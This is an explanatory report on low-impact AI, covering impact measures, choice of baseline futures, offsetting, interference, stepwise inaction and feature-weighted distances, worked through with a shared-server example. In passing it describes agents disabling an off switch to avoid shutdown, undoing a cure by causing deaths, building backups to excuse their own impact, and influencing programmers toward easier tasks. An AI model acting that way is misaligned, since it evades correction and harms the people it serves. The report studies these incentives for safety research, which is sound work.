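# Measuring how far a future departs from the typical one, and choosing the closest acceptable future

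## The idea and its parts

Low impact is a family of proposals in AI safety for systems that finish a task while changing little else in the world. In one version, the system predicts the future that would normally have come about, considers the futures in which its task is done, and brings about whichever is closest to the normal one. The family has no single founding paper. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted the world with the AI switched on to be "not too dissimilar" from a world in which it never turned on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed avoiding side effects as one of five practical research problems and sketched a first measure of the distance between states of the world.

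All these proposals address the same defect. The formal objective given to an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal, usually covers a few things and omits the rest. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if doing so saves even a little time. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but that won't protect the room's electrical sockets or walls. Armstrong and Levinstein make the same point about a very powerful AI, which could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet and "cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient. A designer who responds by adding safety clauses has to write more of them as the system gains more ways to affect the world. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer should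 have formalised something closer to "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible."

Developers now give commercial models roughly this kind of instruction. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". A person can follow such an instruction because they already have a sense of what counts as a change and how much change is too much. Anyone who writes the instruction into an objective has to define both explicitly.

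### The parts, on a shared server

Suppose an agent looks after a shared server in a university department. Someone tells it to free 100 GB by six o'clock, because a simulation needs the space that evening. The agent finds four plans:

- Plan A deletes 40,000 cache files, temporary copies that rebuild themselves overnight.
- Plan B deletes one research archive that nobody can replace.
- Plan C rents an extra disk for 60 dollars.
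- Plan D does nothing, and the task fails.

A *future*, or outcome, is the whole course of the world after the agent acts, as the agent's model describes it. The *world model* is what the agent uses to predict what follows from each action. Here it has to include the facts that the caches rebuild and that the archive has no copy elsewhere. If the second fact is missing, plan B looks harmless, and no measure of change computed from that model will correct the mistake. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Plan A becomes a policy once it also covers, for example, what to do when another program has locked one of the files.

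The *reference future*, called the baseline in the literature, is the typical or default future with which the agent compares the candidates. The usual choice is the future in which the agent does nothing, though others exist. If the agent does nothing on the server, the disk fills up, the simulation stops for lack of space, and the archive is still there next year. The *acceptable set* contains the futures in which the task counts as done, so it includes the results of plans A, B and C but not D.

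A *distance function* takes two futures and returns a number for how different they are. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, assumes that this number obeys the standard rules for distances, including that it is the same in both directions. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) calls it a "deviation" instead, and some of the paper's measures give different numbers in the two directions because they count lost options but not gained ones. This report uses "distance" for both. A reference future and a distance function together make an *impact measure*, which gives a number for how much the system changes the world.

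With *r* for the reference future and *G* for the acceptable set, the rule in its simplest form is:

minimise d(o, r) over all futures o in G

Plan D has distance zero, since its future is the reference future. The rule excludes it only because it lies outside *G*. Without an acceptable set, an agent following the rule would always do nothing.

An agent chooses policies, though, and a world model usually predicts several possible futures for each. Arbital therefore works with an average. It fixes a policy π₀ whose result is "the AI doing nothing" and scores every other policy π by the expected distance between the two results. Applied to a task such as curing cancer, the rule becomes:

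minimise E[d(o(π), o(π₀))] over all policies π that accomplish the task

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, similarly divide the low-impact problem into a default world, a measure of impact and a prediction model. The division is useful because a proposal can be sound in two of these parts and fail in the third.

The server shows how much rests on the distance. The figures below are invented for the example.

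| Plan | 100 GB free at six? | Files missing at six | Files missing a month later | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete caches | yes | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B: delete archive | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: rent a disk | yes | 0 | 0 | 60 dollars |
| D: do nothing | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the distance is the number of files missing at six o'clock, plan C wins with zero. If the agent has no authority to spend money, it chooses plan B, which loses 1 file against plan A's 40,000, and destroys the archive. If the files are counted a month later, plan A also scores zero, provided the caches have been rebuilt. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the rebuild fails completely, the expected number of missing files under plan A is 0.01 × 40,000 = 400, against 1 for plan B, so the agent still destroys the archive. On either date, the count treats a cache file and ten years of measurements as equal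 losses, which nobody in the department would do.

### Which changes count as side effects

A *side effect* is a change that the system causes and the task did not call for. Krakovna and colleagues explain the distinction with two cases. In the first, an agent has to get from one point to another, and the shortest path leads through a vase. In the second, it has to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, but only the eggs have to be broken, since the agent can go around the vase in a little more time. So whether a change is a side effect depends on what other ways there are of doing the task. Losing the archive is a side effect of freeing 100 GB because plans A and C free the space without losing it.

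Later consequences are harder to sort. Arbital gives the example of an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. People will notice and be startled, which seems to be part of the task. If the paint consists of tiny self-replicating machines, their continued replication after the cars are pink is plainly not part of it. A list of design principles from the fiction of AI alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reposted as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, exempts effects that are closely tied to any non-extreme way of doing the task. Its example is an enchanted broom that fills a cauldron and floods the workshop. The flood is not exempt because, averaged over many ways of filling a cauldron, it did not have to happen. By the same test, people's surprise at the pink cars is exempt, but the machines' continued replication is not.

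Arbital considers a similar test and describes a case that the test handles badly. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should do its utmost to prevent a release of radioactivity, rather than aim for whatever consequences a shutdown typically has. People want the consequences to be harmless, and being typical for the task is only a proxy for that, though the two overlap a good deal.

### What a local distance saves

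Naiff and Goel write ε for the amount of impact that people are willing to tolerate. As long as the agent ends up within ε of the reference future, the distance has to be accurate only for pairs of futures less than ε apart. Farther out, it only has to be good enough to steer the agent back. Such a *local distance* must rank futures that all resemble an ordinary day. It doesn't have to determine whether a destroyed world is ten or a thousand times farther from that day than a flooded city is, because the agent should choose neither.

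Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar idea for a distance built from many measurements. The permitted values form a box in a high-dimensional space, with the world without the AI somewhere inside. The AI may change the measured values as long as they stay in the box. The designers hope that the whole box is safe for people, and they don't need to work out what lies outside it.

It is also less harmful for the distance to overstate a change than to understate it. Naiff and Goel point out that if the distance overstates a change, the agent becomes more cautious than necessary and loses some usefulness. If it understates a change, it can let a disaster into the box. This happens on the server, where the file count puts the loss of the archive at a distance of 1, right next to the normal future. So a local distance spares the designer from ranking disasters against one another, but it must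 still place every disaster far away, including those that nobody thought of. That is still a large demand, though smaller than a complete theory of better and worse futures.

### Why few side effects might be easier to specify than no bad effects

Arbital argues that telling a system to avoid only "bad" or "important" effects brings in the full complexity of human values. Somebody would have to specify which of the world's countless variables matter, and they have no short description. The article's hope is that "have fewer side effects" has a simpler core, which a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. A list of forbidden effects also covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw. On the server, a list of protected items might include archives, mailboxes and home directories but omit the small key file needed to read the backups. A general preference for leaving things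 as they are would protect the key file too.

Amodei and colleagues add two reasons. The first is that very different tasks can have similar side effects, so what a system learns about side effects in one job may carry over to the next. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. The second is that side effects are probably bad on average, because they disturb a state of affairs that may already reflect what people want. Most files on a server, for instance, are there because somebody put them there. This second reason is weaker when the state of affairs doesn't reflect what people want. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding side effects is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, for avoiding harm to others, and that there is no reason to prevent a side effect everyone likes.

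Naiff and Goel think that people will also agree more readily about the size of a change than about its value. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that the invasion of Poland was a large event, even though they would have disagreed about its value. Where two people differ about size, a designer can be cautious and take the larger of their two figures, d = max(d₁, d₂). If one researcher calls the cache worthless and another is using it, the designer uses the second researcher's figure. This works well with two researchers, but among several thousand, somebody will consider almost any change large, so a cautious agent will be allowed to do little.

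The most serious doubt comes from Arbital. People are meant to benefit from the completed task, so some of its consequences must not count against the system. If only human values can separate acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones, low impact brings back the complexity it was supposed to avoid. The article offers the simpler core as a hope, without a proof or an experiment, and says that nobody yet knows how to state it compactly. Yudkowsky's list says that the concept is much easier to name than to turn into mathematics, especially when the system builds its own model of the world and the designers cannot know in advance what terms that model will use. The list also warns against reducing impact as far as possible, since the extreme minimum may be grotesque, such as a universe frozen in place.

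Even if the hope fails in its full form, a more modest use may remain. Arbital suggests that a system could sort a plan's effects by size and show the large ones to its operators, who then judge which are welcome. For plan B, a one-line warning that a file with no copy is about to disappear would be enough. Low impact can also be one safeguard among several. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* treats it as one of five separate objectives for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. The others are deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness and a bounded reward for the task.

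### Two strawberries on a plate

In a standard test case, an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a particular plate and do nothing else. Naiff and Goel, who credit the problem to Yudkowsky, say the AI must be powerful, steerable and safe. It must be powerful because copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present technology. It is steerable because it makes the strawberries people asked for, and safe because it then stops. Low impact concerns the requirement to do nothing else.

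"Nothing else" can't be meant literally, because the material for the strawberries has to come from somewhere and the equipment draws power. Even the twitch of a thumb, as Arbital remarks, has minute gravitational effects that eventually reach the other side of the galaxy. The phrase has to mean nothing beyond what the task requires, compared with what would have happened anyway. The test also measures restraint much more than kindness. An AI that cared about people in the ordinary way might well fail it, since there is always someone it could help after making the strawberries.

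The strawberry task also challenges the argument for a local distance. The server task has acceptable futures very close to the normal one, so a distance that is accurate only near the normal future is enough to choose among them. The future with the strawberries contains a machine, or at least a method, for copying living tissue, which the normal future lacks. If the nearest acceptable future is farther away than ε, the agent has to choose among futures for which nobody has guaranteed that the distance is accurate. The method also still exists after the strawberries are on the plate, and people may later use it to develop medicine. Whether that medicine counts as part of the task or as a side effect depends partly on what people would have discovered without the AI, and so on which future the designer takes as the reference.

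## Which future counts as typical

"Typical" has at least four meanings here. It can mean the most probable future, the average of the possible futures, a random draw from the likely ones, or what happens if the system does nothing. The system may behave very differently depending on which of these we measure distance from, as the examples of a coin and an election show.

### A biased coin and a close election

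If a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every toss. The probability of that sequence is 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²²², so it will practically never occur. Any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails is far less probable, at 0.6⁶⁰⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁹². But there are more than 10²⁹⁰ such sequences and only one with 1,000 heads. In about 95 runs out of 100, the number of heads falls between 570 and 630.

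An agent that used that sequence as its reference would have a reason to tamper with the coin. If the distance is the number of tosses that differ, an ordinary run is 400 tosses from all heads, while a rigged run with 700 heads is 300 away. The average sequence is no better as a reference, because with 1 for heads and 0 for tails it has 0.6 in every position, which no coin can produce.

An agent that minimises its expected distance from a random draw also prefers all heads, even though the draw itself looks like a real run. Two independent runs differ on 48 percent of their tosses, so an ordinary run differs from the draw on about 480 tosses. A run of all heads differs only where the draw shows tails, on about 400 tosses. This problem disappears if the distance compares only the number of heads, because 600 is both the most probable number and the average, and a random draw comes close to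 it. The choice of a reference therefore depends partly on what the distance measures.

Even a coarse description doesn't help with an election. Imagine that Alice has a 51 percent chance of beating Bob, and that she would set a certain tax at 20 percent while he would set it at 30. In the average future, the tax is 24.9 percent and Alice holds 51 percent of the office. That future cannot occur, and a system designed to stay near it might push the winner towards a tax rate that neither candidate wanted. If the reference is instead the most probable future, a victory for Bob counts as a deviation, even though it was almost as likely as a victory for Alice. If the reference is a random draw, it has the wrong winner about half the time.

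Predicting what would happen if the system did nothing still leaves more than one possible future. In an election, for example, either candidate could win. The designer has to decide whether to compare with one of the predicted futures, with their average, or with all of them and their probabilities.

Armstrong and Levinstein favour comparing probabilities, and they also use an election to explain why. An AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and partly for that reason the voter chooses Alice, who wins. The breakfast changed the government, compared with the one course of events that would have followed without the AI. They think it should still count as low impact, because many small things could have swung such a close race. They measure impact by the change that someone could have predicted beforehand, so the breakfast has none if Alice's chance of winning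 is 51 percent whatever the AI serves.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, recommend a more general version of the same remedy. They would compare each state's probability given the agent's actions with its probability given the reference behaviour, averaging over every disturbance that the agent did not cause. They knew of no concrete impact measure that did this. The remedy becomes weaker as prediction improves. An agent that knows how apricots affect this voter will predict one probability for Alice given its own actions and another given the reference behaviour, so its breakfast will still count as a large impact.

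### The starting state

Most work on impact measures describes an agent that acts in steps. Let s₀ be the state of the world when the agent starts and sₜ the state after t steps. Let I(s) be the state that follows from s if the agent does nothing for one step, and H(s) the state that follows if an ordinary human operator acts instead. If the outcome is random, I(s) and H(s) are probability distributions over states.

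| Reference | State for comparison at step t | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | the world as the agent found it |
| Never acted | Iᵗ(s₀) | t steps of inaction from the start |
| Stepwise inaction | I(sₜ₋₁) | one step of inaction from where the agent has got to |
| Ordinary operator | Hᵗ(s₀) | t steps of a person's work from the start |

The starting state is the easiest to write down and works well as long as the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise, it penalises the agent for changes that would happen anyway. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of the moving hands of a clock. On the department's server, every file saved during the afternoon takes the disk farther from its state at noon, and the agent can reduce that distance by deleting the new files.

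This is *interference*, which means stopping changes that other people or nature would have made. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who will eat it. Eating the dish can't be undone, so an agent that aims to keep the starting state within reach has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

A formal test for interference comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Remove the reward for the task, so that the agent receives only the score for its impact. Let W(π) be the total score that a policy π then collects, with later steps counting for less, and let π′ be the default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent has an incentive to interfere if

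W(π) > W(π′) for some policy π

An agent with no task should have no reason to depart from the default. If it can raise its score by departing, the measure gives it an incentive to interfere.

Their smallest example has two states. By default the world passes from x₀ to x₁ and cannot return, but the agent can hold it in x₀. The score rewards the agent for states it can still reach, weighted by how likely a later task is to require each one. From x₀ the agent can reach both states, and from x₁ only x₁. If each step counts for 99 percent of the one before, holding the world in x₀ scores higher unless later tasks are at least 100 times as likely to require x₁ as x₀. So an agent rewarded only for keeping its options open will interfere almost regardless of the weights. To fix this, they simulate the default policy alongside the agent and give credit for a later task only to the extent that it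 would also be possible in the default world. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance.

### The world in which the system never acted

In the world where the agent never acted, the person eats the sushi and the clock keeps running, so the agent has nothing to gain by preventing either. Armstrong and Levinstein define this reference precisely with a physical device. The signal that switches on the AI travels through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The reference is the probability distribution over worlds given that the gas blocked the signal. The AI can calculate this distribution even though it is almost certainly running, because a probability conditional on an event doesn't depend on how likely that event is.

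One complication is that people who found the AI silent would probably try again, and the reference would soon contain a working AI. People may also behave differently because they know the AI is running. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore keep it in a sealed box, so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. Many later papers replace the AI that was never switched on with an agent that is on but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that these two references can differ, since an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. On the server, for example, the staff may stop checking the disk once they know an agent looks after it.

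The main weakness of this reference is *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes the wanted results of its task. In another example from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase will fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break unless the agent lifts it off, which earns a one-time reward. Because the vase breaks in the never-acted world, the agent then receives a penalty at every later step for the difference between a whole vase and a broken one. The agent can end the penalties and keep its reward by putting the vase back on the belt.

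Arbital gives a grimmer example of the same problem. An AI has the task of curing cancer with as little impact as possible, and its world model includes the global death rate. The reference is the world in which the AI never acted, where people continue to die of cancer. If the cure saves ten million people a year, the world with the cure has ten million fewer deaths a year than the reference. The AI can close that gap by causing ten million other deaths a year, which returns the death rate to its reference level while still curing the cancer patients.

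This happens even with a bounded penalty if the objective rewards the cure itself but leaves out what people wanted from it. Lindner and colleagues explain that designers tend to leave that out because they cannot assign a reward to each consequence of a task, so they reward a sign that the task is complete. The agent then treats anything without a reward as ordinary impact.

### Stepwise inaction and delayed effects

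Turner and colleagues introduced *stepwise inaction* to remove offsetting. At each step, the agent compares the result of its next action with the result of doing nothing from that moment on. When it lifts the vase off the belt, it is penalized for the difference between holding the vase and leaving it there. At the next step, the vase would be safe even if the agent did nothing, so the agent receives no further penalty and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

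They also describe the assumption behind each reference. Using the starting state assumes that the world is already arranged to suit people's aims. Using the never-acted world assumes that the processes under way at the start suit those aims. Using stepwise inaction assumes that those processes go on adjusting to what the agent does. For example, when an agent rearranges a storeroom, the staff learn the new layout. Returning everything to its old place a month later would disrupt their work a second time, and stepwise inaction gives the agent no reason to do so.

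In its simple form, however, stepwise inaction misses *delayed effects*. Suppose the agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is still whole, so the penalty is small. When the vase is about to hit the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing from then on, so the agent gets no penalty for the breakage.

The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from some point on. After each action the agent runs two of them. One starts from the state that its action produced, the other from the state that inaction would have produced, and the agent compares them at every later step. With bₜ for the stepwise reference state and a number γ between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, the simplest version of the penalty in the 2018 paper has the form

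(1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ d(Iᵏ(sₜ), Iᵏ(bₜ)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Suppose the dropped vase breaks two steps later, and d is 1 when exactly one of the two worlds contains a broken vase and 0 otherwise. The sum is then γ². With γ = 0.99, the agent receives a penalty of 0.98 when it lets go of the vase, nearly as large as the penalty for smashing it immediately.

Turner and colleagues use an agent with an off switch to show how much a rollout can change the penalty. People will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the penalty measures any change in how long the agent could stay on, with each step counting 99.6 percent as much as the one before. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can expect 250 discounted steps. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next and expect 249. Comparing one step ahead therefore gives a penalty of 1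 for disabling the switch at once. But a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing ends in shutdown, so comparing against it gives a penalty of 250. In their experiments, they compared the two rollouts at a single later point, which is simple to compute but, unlike the sum above, misses anything that happens afterwards.

Rollouts also have a flaw: the simulated agent does nothing after one action. Lindner and colleagues point out that such an agent can jump but cannot prepare its landing. An action that is harmless as part of a sequence then looks harmful. On the server, an agent that must restart a service after clearing the caches would predict that the service stays down forever. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action instead.

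### Why a robot should shut the door

Removing every incentive to offset is a mistake. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent should close the door behind it, which is a kind of offsetting because it undoes the agent's own earlier action.

Under stepwise inaction with rollouts, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the door stays open in the simulation. Closing the door afterwards doesn't remove this penalty. Once the agent is outside, the reference includes the open door and the vase that is about to fall, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the reference is instead the world in which the agent never acted, where the door stayed shut and the vase is whole, the agent does have a reason to close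 the door.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) adds a more dangerous case. An agent accelerates a car towards its destination, and the car then keeps its speed by default. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The agent was penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerated. The collision will now happen if the agent does nothing, so stepwise inaction gives it no reason to brake and would probably penalise braking as a departure from the default.

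So the agent should undo some of its effects and keep others. It should close the door, which it opened only to get to the store, but keep the vase on the conveyor belt intact, because that was the purpose of the task. Lindner and colleagues propose to separate the two kinds of effect with a causal graph, a diagram of which events bring about which others. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal and could undo the rest. They leave open how this would work for tasks without a distinct goal, such as keeping a room clean. The proposal also doesn't deal with the harmful consequences of success. The self-replicating paint on the pink cars keeps spreading because the painting worked, so the agent would leave the spread alone too.

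Vika's own solution is to go back to comparing with the world in which the agent never acted, and to rely on the reward to preserve the wanted effects. The agent would earn reward at every step at which the task remains done, so it would lose reward by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harm that comes with finishing the task. Many tasks have no state that counts as done. And an agent that earns reward for as long as the task remains done has a reason to avoid shutdown.

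Where such a reward isn't practical, Vika suggests a hybrid that restarts the never-acted simulation from the current state each time the agent earns a task reward. Until the agent reaches the store, the reference is still a house with its door closed, so the agent closes the door. Once the agent has collected the reward for lifting the vase, the vase is safe in the reference too. The hybrid requires rewards that are rare and given only for real progress. If the designer also gave a small reward for stepping outside, the simulation would restart with the door open, and the agent would again have no reason to close it.

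The harm from offsetting also depends on how much time has passed. Naiff and Goel think that some short-term offsetting is desirable and that even unwanted offsetting may do little damage if it comes soon. Reversing something from long ago can cause severe harm, because people have made decisions that rely on it. It is easy to close a door that has been open for ten seconds, but nobody should undo a medical treatment after a year because the reference future was one without treatment.

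Armstrong raised another doubt about stepwise inaction in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. An agent may disagree with its later self, and may even give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong (2020) concluded that this conflict arises when the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve with its best possible policy, not because the reference moves at every step. Replacing the reference would not remove the conflict, since that dependence comes from how the distance is measured.

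### When doing nothing means a crash

Stepwise inaction also assumes that an agent can stop at any moment without harm. A cleaning robot usually can, but if an agent driving a car round a bend does nothing, the car leaves the road. The agent's actions are then compared with a crash, so almost any lesser damage goes unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues observe in the 2018 paper that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee spills in the crash too.

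The world in which the agent never acted can fail in the same way. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. If the agent never acts, nobody is driving. They regard finding a safe reference for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem that must be solved before anyone uses impact measures for them.

Krakovna and colleagues would reply that a reference was never meant to be safe. In the 2020 paper, they define the default policy as what happens by default, even if the outcome is bad. They don't count that outcome as a side effect because the agent didn't cause it. In the discussion under her post, Krakovna says the same of a death that would have happened even if nobody had deployed the agent. This is reasonable for an agent that watches a stranger's accident, but much less convincing for an agent that is driving the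 car, because a person would otherwise have been driving.

### An ordinary operator as the reference

That suggests taking as the reference what would have happened if an ordinary person had done the job, which is the choice closest to the everyday meaning of "typical". On the bend, the person steers and the coffee stays in its cup, so a spill counts as a departure. On the server, the department's administrator would probably have cleared the caches, so plan A's future is close to the reference. Because the task is done in both futures, the agent has no reason to undo it.

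The literature contains a few similar ideas. Krakovna and colleagues mention "following the road" as a better default for the car, but add that such defaults are hard to define without referring to a particular task. In a comment on Vika's post, TurnTrout proposes training a "dumber" policy and comparing the agent with it at each step, so that the reference reflects what normally happens. Vika's objection to judging what *should* happen partly applies here, because somebody has to supply knowledge of what normally happens in each environment, and impact measures exist largely to avoid that requirement.

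Armstrong and Levinstein put a substitute in the box, perhaps a person or a chatbot, which sends a message if the AI is off, so a sensible message no longer reveals that the AI is running. But an AI that minimizes its impact would then imitate the substitute perfectly and do nothing more. To get useful work out of it, they compare only worlds in which the advice turned out well. If the AI is off, the box recommends one of a thousand stocks at random and picks the best performer one time in a thousand. The world with the AI on has to resemble the world in which that happens. So the AI may recommend the best stock, which the substitute could also have named, but it may not change the world in other ways.

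A reference based on an ordinary operator includes ordinary mistakes. If the administrator tends to delete old archives without looking for copies, the agent receives no penalty for plan B. A careful operator would be a safer choice, but then the designer is describing good conduct as well as typical conduct. The reference also helps little with tasks that no operator can do. Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the plate stays empty in the operator's future. The finished strawberries are then a deviation again, and the agent could reduce it by destroying them.

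### Two systems that excuse each other

All these references describe a world without one system's actions, so they can miss an effect that a second system would also have caused. Arbital credits Armstrong with this observation. Suppose the department installs two agents, P and Q, and each will delete the archive at six o'clock if the other has not done so. If P did nothing, Q would delete the archive, so P's own deletion makes no difference and its impact is zero. The same reasoning gives Q an impact of zero, even though the archive has been deleted.

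An agent could create this situation by building its own backup. At first the backup seems to add no impact, since the two will only do what the agent would have done alone. In the next task, each can treat its own actions as making no difference. A designer could require the agent to count the backup's effect on later tasks. But an agent that minimises impact across several tasks could also lower the total in other ways. One example from Arbital is influencing its programmers to give it less impactful tasks.

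One fix is for each agent to calculate as if the other were switched off. P then compares a world where it deletes the archive with a world where nobody does, so the loss counts in full. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest something similar, making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but they call it a patch for one problem that doesn't guarantee there won't be more.

Armstrong and Levinstein also use the same assumption for a good purpose, to deflect an approaching asteroid with a laser that needs two coordinates. One AI supplies the first coordinate while caring only about worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so its answer has little impact. The other AI reasons the same way about the second coordinate, and together they deflect the asteroid. This works only as long as neither AI can see the other. If two robots met, they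 would have to act on an assumption they could see was false, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. Agents on a shared server have much the same problem, since each can read the other's logs.

Another possibility is to divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for sharing out a joint result. Each participant's share is the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every possible order of arrival. Whichever of P and Q comes first accounts for the whole loss and the other adds nothing, so each bears half. The shares always add up to the full loss, so P and Q can't both be excused. But with 100 identical backups, each agent bears only a hundredth of the loss of the archive, and an agent that weighs its share against the reward for freeing the disk may still decide that the deletion is worth it.

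## Distance measured by listed features of the world

The most direct way to compare two futures is to describe each one by a list of numbers and add up the differences. Each number is a *feature*, such as the count of files on a server, the balance of an account or the temperature of a room. Let φᵢ(o) be the value of feature *i* in future *o*, and let wᵢ be the weight that the designer gives to a difference of one unit. The distance from the reference future *r* is then a *weighted sum*:

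d(o, r) = Σᵢ wᵢ |φᵢ(o) − φᵢ(r)|

The designer can also keep only the *largest difference*:

d(o, r) = maxᵢ wᵢ |φᵢ(o) − φᵢ(r)|

When a plan can lead to several futures, the agent averages the distance over them. Naiff and Goel write the second form this way. Under either form, the distance between two futures is zero if they differ only in unlisted features.

The weighted sum and the largest difference can lead to different choices. Suppose that a dollar and a minute of downtime each have a weight of 1. Renting a large disk for the department's server costs 60 dollars and causes no downtime. A smaller disk costs 40 dollars, but the server is down for 40 minutes while the agent moves files onto it. The weighted sum is 60 for the large disk and 80 for the small one, so an agent that minimizes the sum rents the large disk. The largest difference is 60 for the large disk and 40 for the small one,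 so an agent that minimizes the largest difference rents the small disk. Under this second measure, an agent that has spent 60 dollars can also shut the server down for up to an hour without adding to the distance.

### Weights and units on the server

In the server example, the weights determine whether the research archive survives. Counting the files missing at six o'clock again gives 40,000 for plan A (delete the caches), 1 for plan B (delete the archive) and 0 for plan C (rent a disk), so the agent rents the disk. But departments also care about money, so the designer adds the dollars spent to the measure, with a weight of 1 for each file and w for each dollar. The disk costs $60, so plan C now has a distance of 60w. If w is greater than 1/60, plan C is farther than plan B, and the agent deletes the archive, which is the worst of the three plans.

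No value of w makes the agent delete the caches, because plan A costs no less than plan B and loses more files, so it is always farther away. Only a different feature can change that. If the designer counts gigabytes instead of files, and the archive holds 120 GB, deleting 100 GB of caches is the smaller loss. In the table below, every feature has a weight of 1, and only the features and their units change.

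| Features | A: delete caches | B: delete archive | C: rent a disk | Closest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files missing | 40,000 | 1 | 0 | C |
| Files missing, dollars spent | 40,000 | 1 | 60 | B |
| Files missing, thousands of dollars spent | 40,000 | 1 | 0.06 | C |
| Gigabytes missing, cents spent | 100 | 120 | 6,000 | A |

Each plan wins at least once, although the plans and their consequences are the same in every row. The last row gives a sensible answer by luck, because an archive of 100 GB and caches of 101 GB would reverse it.

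Statisticians commonly fix this by dividing each difference by the amount that the feature normally varies, so that the units cancel. Suppose the number of files on the server usually varies by 5,000 from day to day and the department's spending by 200 dollars. Plan A then has a distance of 8, plan C 0.3 and plan B 0.0002. But the agent then chooses plan B, which deletes the archive, because one missing file is tiny compared with the usual daily change in the number of files.

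The result also depends on how many features describe the same thing. If a dollar weighs a hundredth of a file, renting the disk has a distance of 0.6 and is the closest plan. If the list contains both the department's balance and its total spending, the same 60 dollars count twice, so the distance becomes 1.2 and the agent deletes the archive. Such duplicates don't change the largest difference, but it depends on how the designer divides a quantity up. If a dollar weighs a fiftieth of a file, the disk has a distance of 1.2 by this measure, and plan B is closer. If the department splits the price equally between two accounts that are listed as separate features, the largest difference falls to 0.6 and renting the disk is the closest plan.

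Amodei and colleagues warned that their own measures might be very sensitive to how the state is described and which distance is chosen. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) judged this likely for both Amodei and colleagues' proposal and Armstrong and Levinstein's. Some weighting may still be more neutral than the rest, but a designer who simply lists features and adds them up has no reason to expect to find it.

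Feature distances can at least deal with temporary changes. Naiff and Goel review a version by Griffin, Skalse and colleagues in which the agent pays for the growth of the distance at each step. If d(t) is the distance after t steps and γ the discount for later steps, the penalty for one step is γd(t+1) − d(t). Over T steps, the discounted penalties add up to

γᵀd(T) − d(0)

because all the terms in between cancel. An agent that starts at the reference future has d(0) = 0, so only the distance at the end remains. It may disturb things on the way to its goal as long as it restores them. On the server, this has the same effect as counting the missing files after the caches have rebuilt.

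### Why physics does not supply the features

Positions and speeds don't depend on anyone's opinion, but a designer still has to choose which of them to use as features, because even a single machine has more than one correct physical description. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation and the distance measure. Suppose the reference is the starting state, in which the fan is turning 20 times a second. If the feature is the angle of one blade, the running fan is on average 90 degrees away from the reference, and the agent can reduce the distance to zero by stopping the blade where it began. If the feature is the speed of rotation, the running fan has a distance of zero, and stopping it increases the distance.

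The fan blade's angle is no better as a feature if the reference is the world in which the agent never acted. Suppose the agent opens a door and the draught slows the fan by a tenth of a percent. After a minute, the blade has made 1,198.8 turns instead of 1,200, so it is 72 degrees from where it would have been. But the fan's speed has hardly changed, and people have the speed in mind when they ask someone to leave a fan alone.

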